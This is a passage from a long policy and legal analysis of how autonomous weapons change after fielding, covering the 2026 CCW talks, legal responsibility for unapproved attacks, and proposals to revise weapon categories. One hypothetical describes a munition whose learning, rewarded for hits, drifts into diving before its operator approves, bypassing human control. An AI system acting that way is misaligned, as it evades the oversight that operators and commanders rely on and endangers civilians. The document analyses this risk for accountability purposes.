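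The restriction on learning also lasted into the final week. In den Bosch replaced "substantially" with "material" throughout the text because he thought the older word had some "unhelpful ambiguity", according to the United Nations transcript of September 3. "Material" seems no clearer. A weapon's developers could still argue that a slightly wider search area was an immaterial change, and its operators might disagree.

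Türkiye also stated on record that it reads this restriction as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Navigation seems harmless, but self-protection could include firing back, so what this reading permits depends heavily on how wide the authorised parameters are.

Delegations also disagreed about testing. In den Bosch explained that the group had wanted to limit testing to simulations so that battlefields would not become testing grounds. But delegates couldn't agree on what made a simulation "realistic", and when he removed the word, Australia asked him to put it back. The word is useful because passing many simulations of an empty desert is little evidence of how a munition will behave on farmland.

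The largest deletion was a paragraph on weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The December text said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them. A state could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy them afterwards. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, so In den Bosch dropped the paragraph. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the deletion or worried about it.

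The deleted paragraph would have stopped a state from simply storing a weapon that an update had made incapable of lawful use. The deletion may do only limited harm in the case of software, because engineers can often reinstall the previous version. A weapon that has learned for months would be harder to restore without a saved copy of its earlier settings.

The final report kept the general idea of testing and control over a weapon's life. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records In den Bosch presenting the report a week later. He described measures for various stages of the life cycle, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.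 Some phrases in the September 3 draft may therefore have been changed or dropped in the final report.

### Control at launch or control throughout

The December text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September the phrase had become "control and human judgment", and delegations cared a great deal about the word order. Israel supported the change because it thought the old phrase could suggest continuous human control of a weapon while it operated. According to a United Nations transcript, Israel believed that people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

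The United States had gone further in March, when its delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The phrase resembles the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", which also sets no fixed minimum.

Singapore objected on practical grounds to a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. It argued that an air defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The shootdowns by Patriot crews support Singapore's point about human limits, but they also show why other states are uneasy about letting that point settle the question.

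The ICRC took a position between these views. It said the law doesn't necessarily require people to control the weapon itself directly, but does require them to control its effects in a specific attack. A commander might do this by limiting the area, duration and targets.

People who control a weapon mainly through decisions made before launch depend heavily on it behaving as they expect. If an update has changed the weapon, an operator who watches the whole attack may notice and stop it, but a commander who has set the limits and walked away will find out afterwards. States that reject continuous control therefore have more reason to insist on predictability and on a review of every important change. Russia wanted to leave the methods of control to each state and remove the clause on modifications, and it refused to accept predictability without a definition. Together, those positions would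 leave very little to keep a changed weapon under control.

The United Kingdom came closest to acknowledging this. Its delegate said that control extends over a weapon's whole life cycle, and that focusing on one person at one moment could miss an important part of that control. On this view, an engineer who releases an update exercises control over future attacks. That makes sense if the engineer and the commander each know what the other is relying on.

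Belgium gave a more practical reason for wanting predictable weapons. Its delegate said in March that military commanders were asking for predictable and controllable effects because they would be held accountable if something went wrong.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

Most governments in these talks treat a change after fielding mainly as a reason to review the weapon. The ICRC thinks some changes should make a weapon prohibited. It wants a binding treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

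The ICRC considered the July draft good enough to start negotiations. It particularly wanted to keep the prohibition on weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and saw the predictability requirement as the practical side of the same rule. The United States called the prohibition unclear and said that existing rules already covered it. Both accept that indiscriminate attacks are unlawful, so the dispute is partly about labels. But a specific prohibition would give officials a reason to ask about unpredictability before they field a learning weapon, whereas the general rule might come up only after a bad attack.

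A ban on unpredictable weapons needs a threshold, because every weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Old artillery shells may scatter more widely than learning munitions with strict limits. The ICRC's focus on effects helps set that threshold, because a munition that can't leave an empty stretch of desert poses little danger to civilians, whatever it learns.

The ICRC also wanted the July draft to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the presence of people, and to restrict the remaining weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow. The bus may be a lawful target when a commander launches the weapon and a civilian vehicle again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status in that time. The restriction is a sensible precaution because an attack can go wrong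 even if the weapon learns nothing.

### What a narrow definition would miss

A government could agree to strict rules on autonomous weapons while giving up almost nothing if the definition were narrow enough. For example, a treaty might cover only weapons that learn during use and develop in ways that go beyond human expectations. In practice, that definition would exclude nearly all weapons that change, even though it appears to be written for them.

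Engineers retrain most recognition software before they install it. The treaty wouldn't apply to a weapon updated this way because it learns nothing during use, even if engineers retrain the software every week and the weapon ends up attacking tractors. The treaty also wouldn't apply to a V2U drone whose makers had removed the modem, or to a Molniya that had received new recognition software. The Harpy and the Phalanx would be outside it from the start. No fielded weapon has been publicly shown to learn during use, so a complete ban on such weapons might not remove any from service.

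The word "expectations" would also cause trouble. A developer could write a very long list of things the weapon might learn, then say that none of them was unexpected. If the developer left a harmless improvement in aim off the list, that improvement might make the weapon illegal. Officials could establish that a weapon had exceeded expectations only by watching what it did, so some weapons would enter the class after they had already attacked the wrong target.

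An advantage of a narrow definition is that states might agree to ban the weapons it covers. Weapons that rewrite their own limits in unforeseen ways are hard to justify, and a ban could stop armies from building them. But the ban would need to accompany rules for weapons that people change, as the learning clause does in the UN text. If it replaced those rules, a state could retrain an autonomous drone to attack a new kind of target and truthfully report that it had no autonomous weapons under the narrow definition.

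### Two more years

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do with the report. Many wanted to turn it into a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, including 66 of the convention's parties, just over half. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations in a vote by a UN General Assembly committee. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, asked the conference to open talks on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

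Austria warned in September that another mandate only to discuss autonomous weapons would settle nothing. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign groups called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others.

Russia and the United States opposed binding rules. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully covered these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could have big advantages under the law of war. At the experts' final session, the United States had said that several paragraphs misstated the law or went beyond the group's mandate. Türkiye also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument. China welcomed the report and asked for a mandate that everyone could accept.

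In the early hours of November 21, the conference gave the experts two more years. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. Officials quoted in English in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) said "elaborate", but this may be a difference in translation, since RTS reports in French. Either word lets the experts write a text while their governments avoid saying they are negotiating a treaty.

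The experts may also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to finish one by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said that states had missed an opportunity.

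Both reactions are reasonable. The parties have committed to producing an instrument, which is more than they had managed since 2013. But they could spend two years on it and still disagree about whether it should be binding, and a single state could again block consensus. In the meantime, the agreement creates no new restrictions. A military that retrains a drone's software every two weeks could field about 50 versions before the experts finish, and only existing law and its own policy would determine which versions need a review.

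## Who is responsible when the category has shifted?

Suppose the army fields the invented munition as a weapon that attacks only vehicles an operator has approved, and it later dives on a tractor that no operator approved, killing two farm workers. No treaty on autonomous weapons settles who is responsible for the deaths, so lawyers would apply general rules about states, soldiers, commanders and manufacturers. Responsibility under those rules would depend a lot on how the munition came to attack without approval and who knew that it could.

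### Four legal routes

| Route | What must have happened | What someone must have intended or known | Is "should have known" enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A breach of international law attributable to the state | Usually nothing | The question rarely arises |
| Individual criminal liability | The person contributed to a serious violation | They acted intentionally or recklessly | No |
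| Command responsibility | A subordinate committed a crime, and a superior failed to prevent or punish it | The superior knew, or had reason to know | Only after an alarming warning |
| Maker's liability | A company supplied a defective product, was careless or broke a contract | Depends on national law | Often |

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Crootof (2016) argues in *War Torts* that whatever an autonomous weapon does should count as an act of the state that fields it. If the act breaches international law, the state must make full reparation, for example by paying compensation. But an army that takes every feasible precaution and still hits a tractor may not have breached the law.

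Criminal law is more demanding. Ordinary carelessness is not a war crime, although a soldier who fails to take precautions or seek precise information may face military discipline. A reckless person, according to an ICRC commentary that Crootof quotes, isn't certain of a result but accepts that it may happen. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, meaning that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would occur "in the ordinary course of events". This seems to make it harder to convict someone who was only reckless.

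Command responsibility applies to superiors who had effective control over the person who committed the crime. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a superior has "reason to know" only after receiving information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, so superiors don't become liable just because they failed to seek out such information. There must also be a crime for them to prevent or punish, and a munition can't commit one because it can't intend anything.

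None of these tests depends on whether the human was in, on or out of the loop. An operator who knowingly approves an attack on a school bus commits the same crime as an officer who knowingly sends an autonomous weapon to do it. But the label still matters because people often rely on it to learn what a weapon will do. An officer whose manual describes a munition as semi-autonomous can reasonably expect it to wait for approval. If the munition has since changed, the outdated label is evidence that the officer didn't know about the change, which can be a complete defence to a war crime charge. The same label would be evidence against someone who changed the munition and deliberately left the manual uncorrected.

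The table shows the likely results for four ways the munition might have come to attack the tractor. In each case, the state is also responsible if the attack breached the law of war.

| How the munition changed | Who else may be liable | Who probably escapes |
|---|---|---|
| The commander approved an update | The commander, if reckless | The operator and the maker |
| A unit changed the software without permission | Whoever made the change, if reckless, and a commander who ignored warnings | The operator and the maker |
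| A vendor didn't disclose what its update did | The vendor, mainly to the army | The operator and the commander |
| The munition learned the behaviour | Possibly the maker, to the army | Every individual, at least the first time |

### Changes made inside the army

Suppose the commander approved the link-loss update described earlier, which lets the munition attack when the radio has failed and the operator can't stop it. The commander knew that the munition could attack without the operator's approval, so the commander's criminal liability depends on what they knew about the danger to civilians.

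Suppose testers reported that the software mistakes 5% of farm vehicles for tanks. In a desert with one farm vehicle, the commander accepts a 5% chance that the software will mark it as a target. A court might not consider that reckless, especially if the commander took other precautions. On farmland with 200 farm vehicles, the chance that the software marks none of them is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, if its errors are independent. A commander who has read the report and still sends enough munitions to attack everything the software marks can hardly claim not to have known that the weapon would attack farm vehicles in the ordinary course of events.

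A commander who never saw the report would be much less likely to be prosecuted, even though the farmers were in the same danger. US policy forbids commanders to have a weapon modified in this way without senior approval. Breaking that rule isn't a war crime, but a commander who knowingly broke it would find it harder to claim an honest mistake. The operator would probably escape prosecution because they had no way to stop the attack, and so would the maker if it built what the army ordered and explained the risks.

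Suppose that a technician in the unit, tired of losing munitions to jamming, makes the same change without permission. If the technician realises that the munition might hit farmers and goes ahead anyway, they are reckless. The state is still responsible, because it answers for what its soldiers do in that role, even when they disobey orders.

Command responsibility fits this case best, because a human subordinate may have committed a crime. The commander's liability then depends on whether there were warnings. A maintenance log that listed an unknown software version might be enough, and an earlier attack that no operator had approved surely would be. A commander who had no warning is probably not liable. This gives commanders some reason not to ask too many questions, although the threat of discipline for failing to seek information weakens that incentive.

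If the technician changed the munition by accident while fixing something else, the cases against both the technician and the commander fail. Careless programming is not a war crime, so the commander had no war crime to prevent or punish. National law may go further. Crootof notes that US military law punishes culpably negligent killing, and that Azerbaijan and the Netherlands provide for war crimes committed through negligence.

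The maker might still owe the army something if it promised protection against tampering and didn't provide it. The Department of Defense requires appropriate anti-tamper mechanisms in both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### An update with an undisclosed effect

A vendor sends an update that it says improves performance under jamming. Army technicians install it without learning that the munition can now attack when the radio link fails. The operator and the commander both believe the munition will wait for approval, so neither is reckless. They would lose that defence if they had already heard about a similar attack.

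If an engineer at the company knew that the munition was likely to attack civilians and hid this, the engineer could be guilty of a war crime. More likely, nobody at the company thought about how an operator could veto an attack with the radio off, and failing to think of a risk isn't recklessness. The company may then owe the army money for a bad product, but this doesn't necessarily help the farm workers' families. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who writes about autonomous weapons, says in a Future of Life Institute article that the US military could sue a supplier but that "you don't really have liability in war".

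Families who sue in the United States face a further obstacle. The Alien Tort Statute lets foreigners bring some claims over breaches of international law, but according to Crootof, the Supreme Court presumes that the statute doesn't cover wrongs committed abroad unless they have a strong enough connection to US territory.

Companies still face some legal risk. Pump Court Chambers says that courts in several countries have been willing to question companies, and the individuals who run them, about what they supplied and what they knew. The best evidence of an undisclosed change would probably be in the vendor's test results and version records, which the families would have to obtain.

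The army's testers and the officials who accepted the update may share the blame. They could have found the effect by testing the new software with the link cut. If that test was feasible and nobody ran it, the families' government would have a stronger argument that the army failed to take the precautions the law requires.

### What NSPM-11 demands of vendors

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered a new US autonomy directive, also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "materially modify" an AI system troops depend on without the government's "knowledge and approval". Because this covers the ability to modify a system as well as the act, an agency shouldn't accept an arrangement in which a vendor can send updates straight to munitions, even if the vendor promises never to do so without approval.

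Vendors can still make changes that the government knows about and approves. In the example, the army knew about the update and agreed to install it, but didn't know what it did. The vendor's lawyers would argue that this was enough, while the army's lawyers would argue that the army couldn't approve an effect it didn't know about. The army's reading fits the word "knowledge" better. A contract could settle the matter by requiring vendors to disclose any change to the conditions under which a weapon can attack without human approval.

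The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the demand as a bar on modifying a system "without prior approval", omitting the requirement that the change be material. Agencies have to follow the memorandum rather than this summary. According to Mondaq, the memorandum's principles will probably become requirements in government contracts.

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, sums up the demand as "no kill switches". The main worry behind it seems to be that a company could switch off a system during a war. That would be an obvious problem for the government, but it might go unnoticed if a company quietly made a weapon more autonomous.

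The penalties also do little about a single bad update, because the duty to end contracts covers only repeated violations. Agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to a year, and an army that relied on one vendor's munitions would have an obvious reason to request one. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue the government, so the farm workers' families couldn't enforce it. It could still help them indirectly, because officials who must know about and approve each material change will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know.

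### The munition learned to attack

In another version, nobody changes the code. The munition's software learns to predict which vehicles an operator will approve, so that it can turn towards them early. The learning process rewards hits. Over several weeks, the munition starts its dives gradually earlier, until it sometimes dives before the operator has answered.

The programmers may have been reckless if they knew that learning could bypass the operator and did nothing to prevent it. Any officials who heard about the danger and fielded the munition anyway may also have been reckless. If everyone honestly believed that learning could affect only the steering, no individual is likely to be criminally liable. Command responsibility doesn't apply either, since no subordinate committed a crime. The maker may owe the army compensation for a defect, unless the army agreed to accept the risks of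 learning.

Once commanders hear about the attack, anyone who keeps using the munitions unchanged is now accepting a known risk. Lawyers may still disagree about which munitions the warning covers. Crootof quotes Human Rights Watch, which asked whether one robot's unlawful act would give notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. If all the munitions run identical, frozen software, one incident should alert commanders to the risk in the whole batch. Munitions that learn separately may not all have learned to dive early, but they learn by the same method, which is surely alarming enough to justify an inquiry.

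### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias had cases like this in mind in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He started from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. To be in control, they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives.

Matthias argued that an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their own house is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes, because nobody expects candles to explode.

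A machine that learns during use has no fixed specification of this kind. Matthias gave the example of an elevator system that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Such errors are unavoidable because the system learns by trial and error. Matthias also thought society couldn't realistically give up machines that learn. He concluded that people must either unjustly blame someone who lacked control or accept a responsibility gap.

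The vendor's undisclosed update doesn't create a gap of this kind, because the munition did something its manual ruled out, which makes the case more like the exploding candle. Even for machines that learn, Matthias accepted in a note that a maker might be responsible for selling them without properly advertising the dangers.

The munition that learned to dive early is a better example of his gap, but people had more control over it than his argument suggests. They decided to let the software learn and chose what the learning could affect. A fixed monitor that blocked every unapproved dive would have saved the farm workers. If the engineers knew they needed one and left it out, they are responsible for that decision even though they couldn't predict the attack.

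Matthias also denied that statistics could settle who is responsible. He wrote that knowing 97% of elevators run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. This seems too strict for weapons, since gunners know only roughly where a shell will land and people still hold them responsible for firing it near a village. Learning makes responsibility harder to assign because the statistics may be out of date.

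Almost 20 years later, in an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple. This emphasis on corporate power fits the case of the undisclosed update better than that of the elevator.

### Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, drew a stronger conclusion about weapons in particular. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher, imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own. His argument can be set out in five steps:

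1. A just war requires that someone can justly be responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The designers aren't responsible for choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. Beyond some degree of autonomy, it is unfair to blame the commander, whose orders no longer determine what the weapon does.
4. The weapon can't be responsible, because nobody can punish something that can't suffer.
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is unethical.

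Sparrow defended the first step mainly as a matter of respect, because relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. He compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that their commanders don't fully control but are too young to answer for those choices.

Sparrow also anticipated the reply that a person could approve each attack. He thought this would avoid the problem for a while, but that the speed of combat would eventually exclude people from the decision. Even a pilot who gives final approval may depend on an AI to identify hostile aircraft, and Sparrow doubted whether the pilot could then be fully responsible for a mistake.

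Sparrow's argument applies less directly to weapons like the invented munition. He accepted that existing weapons were still comparable to long-range artillery. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, stress that his argument concerns a machine that can choose its own ends but can't suffer. A munition that has learned to dive too early doesn't choose its own ends. Sparrow also allowed that wars include accidents for which nobody is responsible. He objected to weapons for which it is "typically impossible" to identify anyone responsible, so one unexplained attack wouldn't be enough for his objection to apply.

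But a weapon that isn't especially intelligent could also meet that condition and create the situation Sparrow feared. Suppose an army's munitions receive frequent updates from several suppliers, units make their own changes, and nobody tracks either. Investigators might usually be unable to find out who decided that a munition could attack without approval.

### Which replies survive an unknown change?

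A common answer is that commanders accept the risk when they deploy a weapon, which Sparrow called the approach that militaries preferred. This works for a commander who approved the link-loss update or knew that the munition could learn to attack by itself, but not for one who never heard about the vendor's change. Knowing in general that software sometimes goes wrong can't be enough. As Crootof points out, if it were, commanders would be permanently on notice that their soldiers might commit crimes.

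People can also share responsibility. The vendor's engineers, the army's testers and the official who accepted the update may each have been a little careless. This is often the most accurate description of what happened, but it leaves nobody guilty of a war crime, because carelessness by several people doesn't amount to intent by any one of them.

The lawyer Geoffrey Corn has proposed "procurement responsibility" to fill this gap. Under it, officials who buy weapons would be responsible for objectively foreseeable failures in reviewing them, which might cover the official who accepted the update without a test. Crootof replies that this would make negligence a war crime. Lethal accidents are so common in war, she argues, that almost every commander might become a criminal, and prosecutions would look political. She is probably right about criminal law, but her objection has less force against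 disciplining or dismissing an official who skipped an obvious test.

Champagne and Tonkens offer a different solution, which they call "blank check" responsibility. They don't endorse autonomous weapons, but they suggest that if a country uses them, a senior officer or politician could agree beforehand to answer for whatever the weapons do, in return for the prestige of the office. The person's informed consent would distinguish this from scapegoating.

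The blank check still applies after an unknown change more clearly than the commander's acceptance of risk does, because the signer agrees to answer for things nobody can foresee. But someone who accepts responsibility for a munition that needs human approval to attack hasn't clearly accepted it for one that doesn't. The signer may also have retired by the time an update goes wrong. A signature doesn't show intention or recklessness, so it can't make anyone guilty of a war crime. It can identify someone who has to explain the deaths and perhaps resign, which is part of what Sparrow thought the relatives deserved.

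The shift affects state responsibility least, because state responsibility doesn't depend on what the commander knew. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for fully autonomous weapons, and that punishing individuals deters future crimes and gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty person condemned. Those benefits are good reasons to prosecute people who acted intentionally or recklessly, as well as holding the state responsible. If nobody acted that way, convicting someone would be unjust.

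### Blame for the nearest operator

An operator who has committed no crime may still be blamed when an automated system fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that people may blame the nearest human, who had only limited control, and that this protects the technology's reputation. She compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose when they should have lowered it. As the plane slowed and its nose rose too far, the stall warning stopped because the computer rejected the readings as invalid. When a pilot then lowered the nose, the warning started again. The official French report covered the system's feedback and the crew's training and actions,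 but American news stories focused on the pilots.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the safety driver were possible. A preliminary report by federal investigators later described how the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. The car's built-in automatic braking was off while Uber's software was driving. The investigators also cited the driver's failure to brake in time, and Elish's point is that the driver was one cause among several.

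Elish examined a few famous accidents, so her work shows that the nearest operator can be blamed, but not how often this happens. She wrote about public perceptions, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine involved in six known overdoses. The press blamed the computer, but by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects operators to be most at risk of blame just after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

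The crew of a changed munition would be in this position. If the army has always said the munition has a human in the loop, people who hear about the tractor will assume an operator chose it. The outdated label would therefore help the operator in court but hurt them everywhere else. Investigators can reduce this danger by establishing which software the munition was running before they discuss the operator's conduct. The British inquiry into the 2003 Tornado shootdown set a good example by looking well beyond the Patriot crew's decision.

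### Compensation without a culprit

Crootof thinks lawyers should concentrate on the state when nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes the term "war torts" for serious violations of the law of war that make a state responsible. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can seek compensation. The same act can be both a war crime and a war tort.

Under Crootof's proposal, states would be strictly liable for their autonomous weapons and would have to pay for violations even if they had taken reasonable care. Crootof argues that it would be nearly impossible to prove which designer, programmer or user had been careless. Strict liability would also give states a reason to use dangerous weapons less often, whereas under a negligence rule a careful state would pay nothing however often it used them.

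This scheme would suit the vendor's undisclosed update and the munition that learned, because the families wouldn't have to prove who knew what. A state that has to pay either way also has more reason to find out what changed. But the scheme would apply only to autonomous weapons, and the army would point out that it had fielded the munition as semi-autonomous. Crootof defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, so the changed munition should count. If a treaty instead used each state's official classifications, an outdated label could deprive the families of compensation.

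Crootof believes that states are more willing to pay than to accept moral blame. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States refused to admit fault, but in 1996 it agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007.

Strict liability might not deter a rich military very much, though the payments would still matter to victims' families. The Vincennes settlement came to less than $250,000 for each person killed. At that rate, compensation for the two farm workers would be less than $500,000. If each launch had a 0.5% chance of such an accident, liability would add less than $2,500 to its expected cost.

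A more serious limit is that the 2016 proposal covers only violations of the law. If the army had taken every feasible precaution, the attack on the tractor might have been a lawful mistake, and the families would get nothing. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm in war, however many civilians suffer, and widens her proposal to cover such harm.

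The families would also need somewhere to bring their claim. The International Court of Justice hears disputes between states, and only if they consent. In 2016, 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its compulsory jurisdiction, and China, France, Russia and the United States had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent representatives who could sue states on behalf of victims.

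Governments are unlikely to create such a tribunal soon, since in November 2026 they couldn't agree to say they were negotiating. But as Crootof notes, a single country could begin with its own legislation. The United States already compensates some foreign civilians under the Foreign Claims Act of 1942, and its claims officers often find ways around the Act's exclusions.

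## What could repair or replace fixed categories?

Families can claim compensation only after someone has died, but several proposals would help officials notice earlier that a weapon no longer fits its class. Two would amend the definitions in US policy, and another would replace terms like "in the loop" with a standard of human control. A class could also apply to a single function, mode, attack or software version instead of the whole weapon.

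The table shows how well each proposal would catch the four kinds of change that can follow fielding.

| Proposal | Switch of mode | Update or retraining | Learning in use | New setting or habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpen the definitions | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Cover the software that directs weapons | Sometimes | Often | Sometimes | No |
| Require meaningful human control | If tested | If tested | If tested | If tested |
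| Classify functions, modes or engagements | Yes | If someone revises the labels | Partly | Partly, through logs |
| Tie the class to a version and its uses | If the approved uses list the modes | Yes | Yes, but it may ground the weapon | New settings yes, habits rarely |

### Keep the classes and sharpen them

Tan would keep the Pentagon's classes and clarify them in the revision of Directive 3000.09 that NSPM-11 ordered. The phrase "specific target group", for example, needs clarifying. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select such a group instead of a single target, but the directive doesn't define how narrow the group must be.

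Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the present wording, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one at a time. If so, the swarm could attack tanks from another formation while officials continue to call it semi-autonomous.

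A written limit on search area would help. For example, the directive could treat a target group as specific only if the weapon searches no more than 0.1 square kilometres for it. The update described earlier, which widened a homing munition's search from 0.05 to 0.5 square kilometres, would then cause the munition to be classed as autonomous and require senior review. Without a limit, the update could easily pass as a performance improvement.

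But no single numerical limit would suit every weapon. A warship that can travel at 50 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 870 square kilometres after 20 minutes, so a limit meant for lorries would be useless at sea. A limit on the chance of hitting the wrong target would suit more weapons, but officials would have to estimate the traffic in each area.

Tan also wants the Pentagon to explain how its definitions apply to current weapons, some of which can do more than their users allow. The Altius, an American drone made by Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop". Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether to attack each target. Tan concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on whether people choose to let it act alone. If so, a commander could change the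 drone's category by issuing a new procedure, and a clearer directive should state this.

However, better definitions can't settle what a weapon did. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, to attack convoys and retreating forces in Libya without a data link to its operator. The manufacturer disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. Both sides could agree on a definition and still disagree about what happened. A better definition also wouldn't reveal that a munition had learned to hide lorries from its operator, or that the operator had stopped looking.

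Tan's main reply is that legislators, companies and governments can't argue usefully until they mean the same thing by the same words. With precise terms, testers would also know what to measure. These are good reasons to fix the definitions, but someone still has to make the measurements after each change to a weapon.

A definition can also mention change directly. In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared official definitions and identified four essential aspects: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose. China's 2018 definition goes furthest on adaptation. It is a narrow definition of the kind discussed earlier, covering only weapons that can learn by themselves and exceed human expectations. A French description from 2016 mentions adapting to the surroundings, which could be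 as simple as a drone flying around a hill. The US definition doesn't mention adaptation.

Taddeo and Blanchard avoid the problem with China's definition by making learning optional. Under their definition, a weapon may be able to change its own rules, but it can still count as autonomous if its software is frozen.

### Classify the software that gives the orders

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS think the Pentagon pays too much attention to the drone or missile. They would define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The agent could be inside a munition or in the software that directs it.

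Armies want such software because drones need many people. According to Bondar and Mande, a typical strike by a single FPV drone involves three to six people. Command software can combine sensor feeds, assign tasks and track whose drone is where. Ukraine's system, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and now also handles live video with AI analysis. In March 2026 the Pentagon made its Maven Smart System a formal programme.

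The invented munition attacks only after it receives an approval message, but it can't detect whether a person sent it. Engineers could update the brigade's command software to send approvals automatically whenever a vehicle's match score is above 0.95. The munition's code, operating states and test results would stay the same, but nobody would choose its targets any more. Under the CSIS definition, the update would turn the command software into an autonomous weapon system.

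A careful lawyer might reach a similar result under the present directive by treating the munition and the command software as one weapon system. The UN definition also helps, because it covers combinations of weapons and other technology. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which can leave out a lot. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites three American technologies used in a 2020 demonstration. TITAN gathers data from various sources, Prometheus recognises threats and generates their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matches targets with weapons. A senior Army lawyer pointed out that none of the three is a weapon system, so the directive does not govern them.

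The same chain reveals a weakness in the CSIS definition. Each program does part of the work, so no single program both selects and engages a target. A company could avoid the definition by splitting one program into two. Officials could prevent this by classifying the chain as a whole, and Bondar and Mande argue for treating it as a weapon system in its own right.

They then go too far when they suggest covering any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include a program that schedules ammunition deliveries. Their formal definition is better because it requires the agent to select and engage targets.

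Even that definition could create a lot of work, because a single update to the software directing Ukraine's around 400 types of drone could call every type's class into question. The definition would also miss software that only makes recommendations. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon is building a network of AI agents that gives commanders information faster while keeping human judgement central to every targeting decision. If an officer approves each target, the network stays outside the definition, even if each approval takes no more than a second.

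### Ask whether anyone is in control

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, proposes dropping terms like "human in the loop" when evaluating military AI, partly because they set no minimum standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A person who understands the target and a person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on both count as in the loop.

He also thinks the terms draw attention to operators and away from designers. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker in the Singapore Strait, killing ten sailors. The Navy investigated, blamed the crew, and later charged the captain with homicide. But the National Transportation Safety Board, a US accident investigator, found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. The system was in a mode that let other stations take over the steering, and the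 crew became confused after control moved to one of them. People were steering the ship throughout, so assigning the system a loop category would not have revealed the problem.

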